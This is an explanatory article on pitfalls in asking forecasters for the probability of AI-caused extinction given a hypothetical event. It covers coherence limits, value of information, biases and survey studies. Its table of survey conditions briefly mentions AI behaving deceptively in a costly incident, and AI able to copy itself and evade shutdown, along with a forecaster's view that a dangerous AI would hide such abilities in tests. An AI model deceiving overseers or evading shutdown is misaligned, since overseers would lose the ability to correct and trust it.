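# Design pitfalls in asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe given a hypothetical event

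## What a conditional catastrophe question asks

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event, assuming that another has happened. Researchers who study very large disasters, such as human extinction, collect these forecasts because the disaster is decades away, whereas they can find out much sooner whether the assumed event happens. One such question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 if, by 2030, AI systems in some country have locked at least 1% of the population out of their money for a year or have kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

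In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) put a longer version of this question to a few experts on AI risk and to eight superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Their condition had further clauses about travel, internet access, housing and jobs, and any one clause would satisfy it. They defined extinction as a human population below 5,000 at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

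### The four probabilities

Call the catastrophe U, for the "ultimate" question, and the nearer event c, for "crux". Not-c means that the nearer event does not happen by its deadline. A forecaster can then hold four separate probabilities:

- P(U), the unconditional probability: how likely the catastrophe is with nothing supposed.
- P(c): how likely the nearer event is.
- P(U|c), read "the probability of U given c": how likely the catastrophe is on the supposition that c happens.
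- P(U|not-c): how likely the catastrophe is on the supposition that c does not happen.

Each of these probabilities is one person's degree of confidence rather than a frequency, since nobody can count extinctions, and two sensible people may hold different ones. The vertical bar marks the supposition. *Interpreting connexive principles in coherence-based probability logic* (Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2021) quotes a footnote on supposing by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote that two people who argue about "If A, will C?" while in doubt about A are "adding A hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and reasoning about C from there. If A turns out false, their conclusions no longer apply. A respondent who states P(U|c) is therefore not predicting c and need not think it likely.

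P(U|c) is the probability that U and c both happen divided by the probability of c, if P(c) is above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. About 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older at the start of that year, and about 1.36 million of them died during it, so the probability of death given that age was 1.36/16.6, or 8.2%. For Americans of all ages, the probability was under 0.9%.

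A single identity, which statisticians call the law of total probability, ties the four quantities together:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not-c) × P(U|not-c)

Because c either happens or does not, the unconditional probability P(U) is the average of P(U|c) and P(U|not-c), weighted by the probabilities of c and not-c. If a forecaster's P(U|c) is above P(U), their P(U|not-c) must be below it, so they should be somewhat less worried if c does not happen.

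### A worked example

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1%, the nearer event at 4%, and the catastrophe given the nearer event at 16.8%. Counts are easier to work with than percentages. *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* (Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved conditional-probability problems when they saw counts of cases, against 4% when they saw probabilities. We can therefore represent the forecaster's beliefs as 100,000 possible futures in the same proportions.

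| | Catastrophe (U) | No catastrophe (not-U) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| c happens | 672 | 3,328 | 4,000 |
| c does not happen | 328 | 95,672 | 96,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 96,000 futures without c, 328 end in catastrophe, so P(U|not-c) is about 0.34%. The forecaster never had to state that number, because it follows from the other three and the identity.

How much does c matter to this person? One answer is the relative risk, P(U|c) divided by P(U), which here is 16.8: the catastrophe is 16.8 times likelier if c happens than the forecaster thinks it now. (Epidemiologists normally use the same name for P(U|c) divided by P(U|not-c), which would be about 49. McCaslin and colleagues divide by P(U), and so does everything below.)

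The other answer is the likelihood ratio, P(c|U) divided by P(c|not-U). It compares how often c occurs in futures that end in catastrophe with how often it occurs in futures that do not. In the table, c occurs in 672 of the 1,000 futures with a catastrophe (67.2%) and 3,328 of the 99,000 without one (about 3.4%), so the ratio is about 20.

Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the change in belief. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

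odds of U given c = odds of U × likelihood ratio

The forecaster starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or 16.8%.

When the catastrophe is improbable, the two measures nearly agree, as 16.8 and 20 do. They differ more for forecasters who are already worried. A forecaster who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, and the same likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 5 to 1, or 83%. The relative risk is only about 4.2, and it could not have exceeded 5 because no probability exceeds 100%. The two forecasters interpret the evidence identically, but their relative risks would suggest that the worried one gives c much less weight. The likelihood ratio is therefore better for comparing sceptics with pessimists.

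### What P(U|c) is not

Three other quantities sit close enough to P(U|c) that a respondent in a hurry may report one of them instead.

The joint probability of U and c is the chance that both happen. In the worked example it is 672 in 100,000, or 0.67%, about a twenty-fifth of P(U|c). Respondents give it by mistake when they picture the whole story, first the incident and then the extinction, and judge how likely that story is. A ticket that pays $100 only if both events happen is worth 67 cents to the forecaster in the example. In the scheme that Pfeifer and Sanfilippo describe, a ticket on U given c also pays $100 if both events happen and nothing if c happens without U, but the seller refunds the buyer if c doesn't happen. That refund raises the fair price to $16.80. If a respondent's P(U|c) for a plainly alarming event is lower than their P(U), a likely explanation is that they gave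 the joint probability instead.

The reverse conditional, P(c|U), is the chance that c happens given that the catastrophe does. In the example it is 67.2%, four times P(U|c). In the American figures, 8.2% of people aged 75 or over died in 2000, but 57% of the people who died were 75 or over. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have breast cancer, but only about 14% of women with a positive mammogram have the disease. Trained professionals confuse the two conditionals. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* lists this "inverse fallacy" among the most prominent errors physicians make, and cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a problem of this type.

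Forecasters can confuse the probability of an event given a condition, P(U|c), with the probability of the condition given the event. This mistake is probably more tempting with catastrophes, because people think about extinction by telling stories about it. Rapid growth in AI revenue, one of the conditions McCaslin and colleagues tested, is part of nearly every story in which AI destroys humanity. But it is also part of many stories in which nothing terrible happens, and P(U|c) depends on both kinds of story.

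P(U|c) also differs from the probability that c would *cause* U, because c can raise the probability of U just by being a sign of a danger that already exists. McCaslin and colleagues let their interviewees name any event that would shift their estimate, whether or not it would bring about the catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind *Conditional Trees*, once asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial had found a fivefold gain in people's laboratory skill from access to large language models. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that they thought a human-caused disease outbreak would then be about twice as likely, even though the trial's result could not cause one.

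### Why anyone asks

One reason to ask conditional questions is to find warning signs. Governments cannot wait for extinction before responding, but they can watch for earlier events, such as frozen bank accounts or a particular score on a test. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Other surveys ask respondents to suppose an entire scenario. In one from mid-2026, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progress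 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid by 2030.

People also ask conditional questions to learn what would change forecasters' minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with domain experts who put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and sceptics who put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts most. The answer to one of the best questions they found should narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of twenty, which suggests that the events of the next few years won't resolve most of the disagreement.

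The exercise can also change a forecaster's own estimate. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives an example in which a forecaster starts with a P(U) of 10%. The forecaster then separately estimates the probability of a related event, of U if that event happens, and of U if it does not, and combines these using the total-probability identity to get 13%. Neither figure is necessarily right, but the forecaster now knows that the first came from less thought.

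P(U|c) alone is not enough for any of these purposes. An alarming event that will almost certainly never occur is a poor warning sign, and so is a near-certain event that would not change anyone's view. McCaslin and colleagues therefore rank questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects, on average, to revise P(U) after learning whether c happened.

The average has to be one of sizes. In the worked example the forecaster has a 4% chance of moving up by 15.8 percentage points and a 96% chance of moving down by about 0.66, and if up counts as plus and down as minus the two cancel exactly. They always do, for anyone who respects the identity. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this by measuring each move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. For a move from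 probability q to probability p it is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the value of information is the average over the two outcomes:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not-c) × D(P(U|not-c), P(U))

This number has a maximum that depends on the forecaster's initial probability, P(U). A forecaster who is nearly sure that U will not happen has little left to learn. The most informative discovery possible would settle whether U happens, and its value is the entropy of U, which measures the forecaster's current uncertainty: −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U)). McCaslin and colleagues report the number as a share of this maximum so that they can compare forecasters with very different initial probabilities.

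With natural logarithms, the worked example has a value of information of 0.016, out of a maximum of 0.056. Learning whether c happens would therefore remove, in expectation, about 29% of the forecaster's uncertainty about U. Real questions rarely come close to that percentage. The question about frozen assets and lost votes averaged 3.55% among the superforecasters, and most of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

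The measure concerns only belief, whereas decision theorists usually use "value of information" to mean how much knowing the answer would improve a person's choices. A question can score well on this measure even if no one could act on the answer, or if the forecaster is wrong about what c would indicate.

This arithmetic assumes that forecasters hold the four probabilities and report them faithfully, but there are several reasons to doubt that real respondents do. They often give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. They may weigh evidence differently, and perhaps less heavily, when they only imagine it than when they see it. Their answer for P(U) can bias their next answer towards it, so the order of the questions matters. Their estimates may hardly change when the hypothetical disaster is a thousand times larger, and very small probabilities are hard for anyone to tell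 apart. If c is worded loosely, two respondents may imagine quite different events and so seem to disagree about U. Nobody will be able to collect a reward for correctly forecasting human extinction, so respondents who would rather make an impression than report their beliefs have little to lose by doing so.

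## Coherent answers and how forecasters fall short of them

### A ceiling on the conditional answer

Suppose a forecaster puts the catastrophe at 1%, the nearer event at 20%, and the catastrophe given the nearer event at 10%. Each number looks reasonable alone, but nobody can consistently hold all three. The last two imply a 2% chance that both things happen, and the catastrophe cannot be less likely than the catastrophe plus something else. Solving the total-probability identity for the number the forecaster did not give produces a negative probability:

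P(U|not-c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / P(not-c) = (1% − 2%) / 80% = −1.25%

The rule this forecaster broke is easy to derive. Every future in which c and U both happen is a future in which U happens, so P(c) × P(U|c) can be at most P(U). Dividing both sides by P(c) gives a ceiling:

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

For this forecaster the ceiling is 5%. Dividing the ceiling by P(U) shows that the relative risk can never exceed 1/P(c). An event with a 50% chance can at most double the forecast probability of extinction, and one with a 20% chance can at most multiply it by five. The limit is tighter for likelier events because a forecaster who expects an event should already have counted most of its effect in P(U).

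Written for probabilities instead of odds, Bayes' rule is P(U|c) = P(c|U) × P(U)/P(c). The ceiling is P(U)/P(c), so the answer as a share of the ceiling is P(c|U). An answer near the ceiling therefore implies that the catastrophe rarely happens without c, and an answer exactly at the ceiling implies that it never does. In the previous section's worked example, P(U) was 1% and P(c) was 4%, so the ceiling was 25%. The forecaster's answer of 16.8% was 67.2% of the ceiling, and c occurred in 67.2% of the futures that ended in catastrophe.

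P(U|c) also has a minimum, because P(U|not-c) cannot exceed 100%. This minimum matters only to people who think both events are likely. Someone with a P(U) of 60% and a P(c) of 80% has to put P(U|c) at 50% or more.

The ceiling restricts sceptics much more than pessimists. If c is no more likely than U, the ceiling is 100% or higher and rules nothing out. A pessimist with a P(U) of 20% can therefore give any conditional probability for an event with a 15% chance and stay coherent. For a sceptic with a P(U) of 0.1%, the ceiling for the same event is 0.67%, so even an answer of 1% is incoherent. The number of incoherent answers therefore partly reflects how low people's starting probabilities are, and we shouldn't treat it as a measure of how carefully they answered.

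### Two studies of forecasts about AI

Two Forecasting Research Institute projects published in 2024 collected these three probabilities from people who had thought about AI risk at length. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their P(U) and then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would raise it a lot. By default they did this for 2030, 2050 and 2070 in turn. A team of question writers turned the notes into 75 forecasting questions with criteria for deciding the answer.

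Answering 75 conditional questions carefully would have been exhausting, so eight superforecasters first screened them with quick answers, spending about one minute on each. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well stood in for the experts at this stage. They turned out to be poor stand-ins, as a question chosen at random from the bottom half of the screening ranked second among the real experts' questions for 2030. The main survey had thirteen questions, including two popular ones from a forecasting website. The same eight superforecasters answered all thirteen and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so no question had more than six expert answers.

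The superforecasters' mean P(U) was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%. The table gives some of the results, including those for one question that only the superforecasters saw, in a later round.

| Nearer event | P(c), superforecasters | Relative risk, superforecasters | Relative risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively (by 2050) | 6% | 23.2 | – |
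| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 16% | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively in a costly incident (by 2030) | 32% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens possible and soon affordable (by 2030) | 39% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Spending on computing is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (by 2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 4.2 |
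| No general AI exists that is both capable and aligned (by 2070) | 34% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

In the second row, P(c) is 16%, so the relative risk should not exceed about 6, but the table lists 13.4. The top row has the same problem. This can happen even if every individual was coherent, because both columns are averages over people. The lockout average comes mostly from the superforecaster in the previous section who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised P(U) a hundredfold. That person could coherently have answered anything up to 20%, and their answer of 10% implied that about half of all AI extinctions would include such an event. The other seven superforecasters averaged a relative risk of about 1 and thought the event far more likely. Averaging the two quantities separately produced a pair of numbers that no coherent forecaster could hold. Anyone checking coherence has to check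 each person's answers separately, and anyone quoting a group's relative risk next to its P(c) should expect the two to be inconsistent.

Most answers were also much less extreme than the averages. The middle half of the superforecasters' relative risks ran from 1 to 1.5 for both the 2030 questions and the later ones. On every question, at least one respondent took little or no information from the event.

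When a forecaster submitted a set of answers in which P(c) × P(U|c) exceeded P(U), the survey software prompted the forecaster to revise them, once per question. The researchers later wrote to anyone whose answers were still incoherent. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters "often initially struggled" to give coherent conditional forecasts, that their own team finds such questions hard, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask them. These eight superforecasters had excellent records and had just spent weeks debating AI risk with experts in the institute's other project, so their difficulty probably came more from the task than from a lack of numeracy, and people with less practice should do worse.

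A follow-up survey left less room for this kind of error. Seven of the superforecasters gave a probability for each of the sixteen combinations of yes and no on four of the questions, and gave P(U) conditional on each combination. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the survey form showed each person the overall P(U) that their answers implied. The average P(U) was now 0.94%, up from 0.25%. Two people accounted for most of the rise, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. About seven months had passed, and McCaslin and colleagues cannot tell whether news about AI or the exercise itself changed the forecasters' minds.

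The institute's other project was the collaboration between worried experts and sceptics mentioned in the previous section. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It had eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The catastrophe in question included extinction and also a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, and worked with the researchers to list about 250 ideas for nearer events whose outcome might change their views. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of the best ideas into questions, which participants forecast in ten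 minutes each. They spent about an hour on each of the most promising questions.

One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If so, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 0.25%, and the median worried participant's from 22.9% to 30.5%. But one worried participant, under the alias Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous system would be unlikely to reveal these abilities in a test, so a system that did would probably be safe. These answers are coherent, because Ume gave the event a 6% chance, which implies a probability of catastrophe of about 64% if it doesn't happen.

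In an appendix to the report, Rosenberg and colleagues describe checking the participants' 647 sets of the three probabilities for coherence. They asked for revisions where the implied P(U|not-c) was negative, but six sets were still incoherent afterwards. Seven more sets implied a P(U|not-c) of exactly 0% or 100%, which is coherent, but the researchers thought it so implausible for these questions that they treated the answers as mistakes. They dropped all thirteen sets, or 2% of the total. Four of the thirteen came from a single question about whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk.

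The two per cent figure is less impressive than the report suggests when it takes it as a sign of people who "know what they're doing". It describes answers after the requests for revision, whereas the problems in *Conditional Trees* arose in first attempts. The test is also easy to pass. According to the appendix, "Even a dart-throwing chimp would generate a coherent set sometimes." If each of the three numbers is picked uniformly between 0 and 100%, the answers stay under the ceiling three times in four and satisfy both the ceiling and the floor half the time. Half of the real participants also had such high starting probabilities that they were seldom at risk of exceeding the ceiling.

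### The errors behind a breach

McCaslin and colleagues call exceeding the ceiling the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

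Another experiment in the same paper is closer to catastrophe forecasting. At a congress of professional forecasters in 1982, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

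A conditional question about extinction does much the same thing. A forecaster asked for P(U) without prompting may not think of any route to extinction that seems realistic, and so give a tiny probability. The condition then supplies the beginning of a route. If the forecaster's P(U|c) exceeds the ceiling, the error may be in the original P(U) rather than in P(U|c), because the original estimate left out a route that the forecaster finds believable once someone points it out.

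When the software asks for a revision, the forecaster who gave P(U) = 1%, P(c) = 20% and P(U|c) = 10% can become coherent by raising P(U) to at least 2%, lowering P(c) to 10% or less, or lowering P(U|c) to 5% or less. The laws of probability allow any of these. Lowering P(U|c) is probably the most tempting, since it is the answer on the screen and the forecaster has already committed to P(U), but it discards whatever the condition brought to mind. A forecaster who lowers P(U|c) to exactly 5% also claims that the catastrophe cannot happen without c, which is the kind of answer that Rosenberg and colleagues threw out as a mistake.

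Forecasters can also give incoherent answers by confusing P(U|c) with P(c|U). The best-known evidence is a mammogram problem in David Eddy's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982), similar to the one described earlier. The correct probability of cancer given a positive X-ray was between 7% and 8%, but about 95 in 100 doctors put it at around 75%. Their answer was close to the share of cancers that the X-ray detects, which is about 80%.

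If the forecaster in the previous section's example made this mistake, they would answer 67.2% instead of 16.8%. The software would flag that answer because it exceeds the 25% ceiling. The software would usually catch this confusion when the catastrophe is rare and c is fairly common in stories about it, because the reversed answer is then far too high.

The check can't catch the opposite mistake, giving the joint probability of U and c instead of P(U|c). The joint probability can't exceed P(U), and the ceiling is never lower than P(U), so such an answer always passes. In the worked example, the forecaster would report 0.67% where they meant 16.8%, and the check wouldn't flag it. A survey that corrects only answers above the ceiling therefore removes errors that exaggerate the effect of c and keeps errors that understate it. Its corrected averages may make warning signs look weaker than the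 respondents think they are.

### Coherence as a guide to accuracy

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so it would be very useful if coherent forecasters were also accurate ones. There is decent evidence that they are on questions whose outcomes are known. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people can apply the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%, and a combination of events can be no more likely than any one of them. In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on the scale also made more accurate forecasts. The scale explained differences in accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure they collected.

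This evidence about people suggests that a survey of extinction risk might benefit from recruiting high scorers or giving their answers more weight. It does not show that making a given set of answers coherent also makes them more accurate. The tournaments could also test only questions that someone could later settle.

Other researchers adjust the answers themselves. The usual method is to have a computer find the coherent set of probabilities closest to the ones a person gave, measuring distance as the square root of the summed squared differences. This distance also measures how incoherent the person was. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, adjusted answers in this way and then averaged them across people, giving more weight to those whose answers had needed less adjustment. They used data from two older studies. In one, 58 students judged sets of related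 statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or other of them was. In the other, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics that the experimenters gave them.

Compared with a plain average, weighting by coherence cut the error by up to 21% for the general-knowledge statements and up to 38% for the turtle problems. Collins and colleagues explain the two results differently. The turtle problems could be solved by applying Bayes' theorem to the given statistics, so reasoning coherently led people to the right answers. With the moon landing, knowing the answer made people coherent. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong will give 100%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if they have never heard of the rule. Consistent with this, the weighting helped most when the related statements were far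 apart in the questionnaire, because people who were guessing could not remember their earlier guesses well enough to match them.

Neither explanation applies very well to extinction. Respondents don't know the right answer and have no statistics from which to calculate it. Someone whose P(U), P(c) and P(U|c) fit together may have a well-considered view of AI, or may be good at arithmetic. In the general-knowledge study, people's coherence on the other questions also only weakly predicted their accuracy on a given question. The case for using coherence to screen out respondents who did not understand the task is therefore much stronger than the case for treating the most coherent forecaster as the best informed.

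Automatic adjustment has a further problem when probabilities are very small. For the earlier forecaster who answered 1%, 20% and 10%, the closest coherent set is a P(U) of 1.95%, a P(c) of 19.9% and a P(U|c) of 9.8%. The adjustment nearly doubles the probability of human extinction and barely changes the other two answers, because the smallest change that removes the contradiction is mostly an increase of about one percentage point in P(U). The method treats a shift from 1% to 2% as equal to a shift from 50% to 51%. The adjusted set also implies that the catastrophe can't happen without c.

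The method comes with a mathematical guarantee that adjustment improves accuracy, but Collins and colleagues state it for rules that involve only adding and subtracting probabilities, whereas the ceiling involves multiplying two of the respondent's answers. For a survey about extinction, it seems wiser to show people the contradiction and let them decide what to change.

Some researchers also change the kind of judgement they ask for. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* combines adjustment and weighting with two ways of getting probabilities, asking for them directly and deriving them from relative judgements. It cites earlier work in which relative judgements had an advantage. Forecasters might find it easier to say that an incident would make extinction three times likelier than to give two tiny percentages, but they could still exceed the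 ceiling by naming a multiple above 1/P(c).

### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, and researchers test their coherence with imaginary bets. The idea comes from the Dutch book argument. If someone's probabilities are incoherent, a trader can offer them a set of bets that are each fair by those probabilities but together lose them money whatever happens.

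The forecaster who answered 1%, 20% and 10% would lose money by accepting three bets at prices that match those answers. They sell a ticket for $1 that pays $100 if U happens. They pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if U and c both happen, with a refund if c doesn't happen. They also pay $2 for a ticket that pays $10 if c happens. Their gains and losses are as follows.

| Outcome | Sold: U | Bought: U given c | Bought: c | Total |
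|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and U | −$99 | +$90 | +$8 | −$1 |
| c without U | +$1 | −$10 | +$8 | −$1 |
| U without c | −$99 | $0 | −$2 | −$101 |
| Neither | +$1 | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |

The sure loss of $1 is 1% of the $100 stake, the same as the gap between the implied joint probability of 2% and the stated P(U) of 1%. A trader's guaranteed profit can therefore measure how incoherent a forecaster is, and we can calculate it without waiting until 2100.

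*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes such a test for conditional forecasts. The model gives the probability of P, of Q given P, and of both P and Q. The third should equal the product of the first two. If it doesn't, an imaginary trader looks for three coherent forecasts that would outscore the model's by the same margin in every possible outcome, including the one where P doesn't happen, which cancels the conditional forecast. This margin measures the inconsistency.

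Unlike the ceiling, this test asks for the joint probability separately, which could help with human respondents. A forecaster who confuses P(U|c) with the joint probability, and gives 0.67% for both when P(c) is 4%, still satisfies the ceiling. But the joint probability should then be 4% of 0.67%, or about 0.03%, so this test would reveal the confusion. However, it requires another question for each event, and people who have just answered one version can copy the number or work out what the other should be.

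*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) takes the idea further by measuring the profit available from all of a model's forecasts together. Zero profit means that the set is coherent. This measure can catch a contradiction that involves many forecasts at once, which separate tests of selected rules can miss. The paper tries it on stock market forecasts. Such a thorough test is practical because a language model can answer hundreds of related questions without getting tired. *Conditional Trees* considered even sixteen combinations of four events so laborious for people that it put them only to the superforecasters.

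### Answers that pass every check

Suppose a respondent gives their P(U), guesses at P(c), and then repeats their P(U) as P(U|c) for every condition. The implied joint probability is P(c) × P(U), which is never above P(U). The implied P(U|not-c) also equals P(U), so it cannot be negative, and no trader can find a set of bets that is sure to win. These answers are coherent for any condition, whether it is an AI killing a million people or rain in Paris next Tuesday. Someone who had considered each event and found it irrelevant would give the same answers as someone who had not read the conditions.

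Collins and colleagues found a simple version of this in the turtle data, where four participants answered 50% to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent but badly wrong, and the methods that favoured coherence most strongly gave them a great deal of influence. Accuracy got slightly worse in larger groups, which were more likely to include one of the four.

In the AI studies, participants often gave the ambiguous answer that their probability would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if, in some year by 2070, the world economy were at least 15% larger than its previous record. Four of the eleven sceptics said that this would not change their probability of catastrophe. One of them, alias Flint, explained that an AI catastrophe would come from AI having the wrong goals and that the link with growth was hard to see. Flint's answer was a considered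 judgement, whether or not it was right, but a reader who saw only the numbers could not tell Flint from a participant who had skipped the question.

Coherence also did not settle who was right among the forecasters whose estimates changed with the condition. Two participants in the worried group, called Vincent and Stella, gave coherent answers that moved in opposite directions. Vincent put the probability of catastrophe at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI capable of transforming the economy would probably be capable of destroying humanity. Stella put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without it, reasoning that growth controlled by humans would show that they had learned to control AI.

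The best sign that some unchanged answers reflect a lack of thought comes from the two rounds of *Conditional Trees*. In the one-minute round, the superforecasters' answers were perfectly coherent, and all of them implied that the forecasters would learn nothing about extinction from whether revenue from deep learning doubled every two years. Two months later, with about 20 minutes for the question, the same group gave it an average relative risk of 2.5, and it ranked second among the questions for 2030. Some of the change may have come from events in between, and the group was so small that one or two large revisions could account for the average. Still, at least some of these forecasters had an opinion about revenue and extinction that their quick answers did not include.

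Their answers to the other 2030 questions were also unstable. Across all of them, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute values was 0.2 for P(U|c) and about zero for the value of information. Answers to the later-dated questions were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 for P(U|c). The researchers had reworded a few questions between the rounds, but not the one about AI locking people out of money and voting. On that question, the value of information for the superforecaster whose answer dominated the average was 1.8% of the maximum in the one-minute round and 25% in the 20-minute round.

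## Hypothetical evidence compared with observed evidence

A superforecaster who spends the full 20 minutes on a conditional question still only imagines the event. If AI really locked people out of their bank accounts, the same forecaster might then give a quite different probability of extinction from the one in the survey. Psychologists and economists have directly compared how people respond to imagined and observed evidence, mostly in experiments with cards and coloured balls. Participants usually used evidence less well when they only imagined it, and often changed their probability estimates too little.

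### The argument that conditional answers are too low

An ideal forecaster whose P(U|c) is 16.8% today, and who later learns that c has happened, should then assign U a probability of 16.8%. This is because learning c only rules out the futures without c, which the forecaster had already set aside when supposing c. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, add that this rule applies only if the reasoner learns "nothing else relevant". They note that the rule remains contentious, although a reasoner who violates it will accept bets that are sure to lose.

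People tend to revise a probability less when they suppose that something has happened than when they learn that it has. If extinction forecasters do the same, the P(U|c) they report for an alarming event is lower than the probability they would reach on learning that it had happened. The event then looks like a weaker warning sign than they would consider it if it happened.

### Cards and elections

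Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. In the first two, each participant saw 20 cards for about half a second each. Every card had a green or yellow square on the top half and a dog or duck on the bottom. The participant then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. In the learning group, the experimenter uncovered half of the card, say a green square, and asked how likely the other half was to show a dog. In the supposing group, the card stayed face down, and the experimenter asked the participant to suppose that the square was green and judge how likely the other half was to show a dog.

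The learners missed the true proportion by an average of 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 13 in the second, while the supposers missed it by 16 and 21. The supposers' answers were further from 50% than the learners' in the first experiment, which used fairly even decks (in one, five of the nine green cards showed dogs), but closer to 50% in the second, which used lopsided decks (in one, nine of eleven did). Their larger errors therefore did not come simply from adjusting their estimates less. Seeing an actual green square may also have helped the learners remember the cards they had glimpsed, an advantage unrelated to supposing.

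The third experiment is more like forecasting. Sixty students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Learners first watched the experimenter look up Clinton's result in another state on a website. Supposers only supposed that result, and a control group heard about no other state. When asked whether the second state had gone the same way as the first, learners gave an average probability of 64% and supposers gave 53%. The control group gave 51% for the same outcomes, so supposing had almost no effect. It should have had some, because 60% of the pairs of states had gone the same way.

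This gap is probably somewhat too large, because the learners also learned other relevant information. Each learner answered five questions, so by the last one they had seen Clinton's real results in five states, while the supposers had seen none.

### Balls drawn from bags

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger and cleaner test. Their participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, saw two bags of blue and orange balls and knew how many of each colour were in each bag. A computer picked a bag by a virtual coin toss and drew one ball from it. The task was to give the probability that the ball came from bag A. Everyone did this ten times, with different mixtures of balls. The researchers analysed the answers of the 450 people who passed a test on the instructions, 150 in each of three groups:

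- One group saw the colour of the ball and then answered.
- Another answered before seeing it, for one colour that the computer chose at random: suppose the ball is blue.
- The last group also answered before seeing it, but for both colours, side by side on the same screen.

Aina and colleagues use the term *hypothetical thinking* for supposing a colour and *contrast reasoning* for comparing the two possible colours. The people who supposed one colour did only hypothetical thinking, while those who supposed both colours also did contrast reasoning.

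| | Colour seen | One colour supposed | Both colours supposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (percentage points) | 7.2 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Responsiveness to the evidence (1 is correct) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Contradictory pairs of answers | 6% | 14% | 8% |
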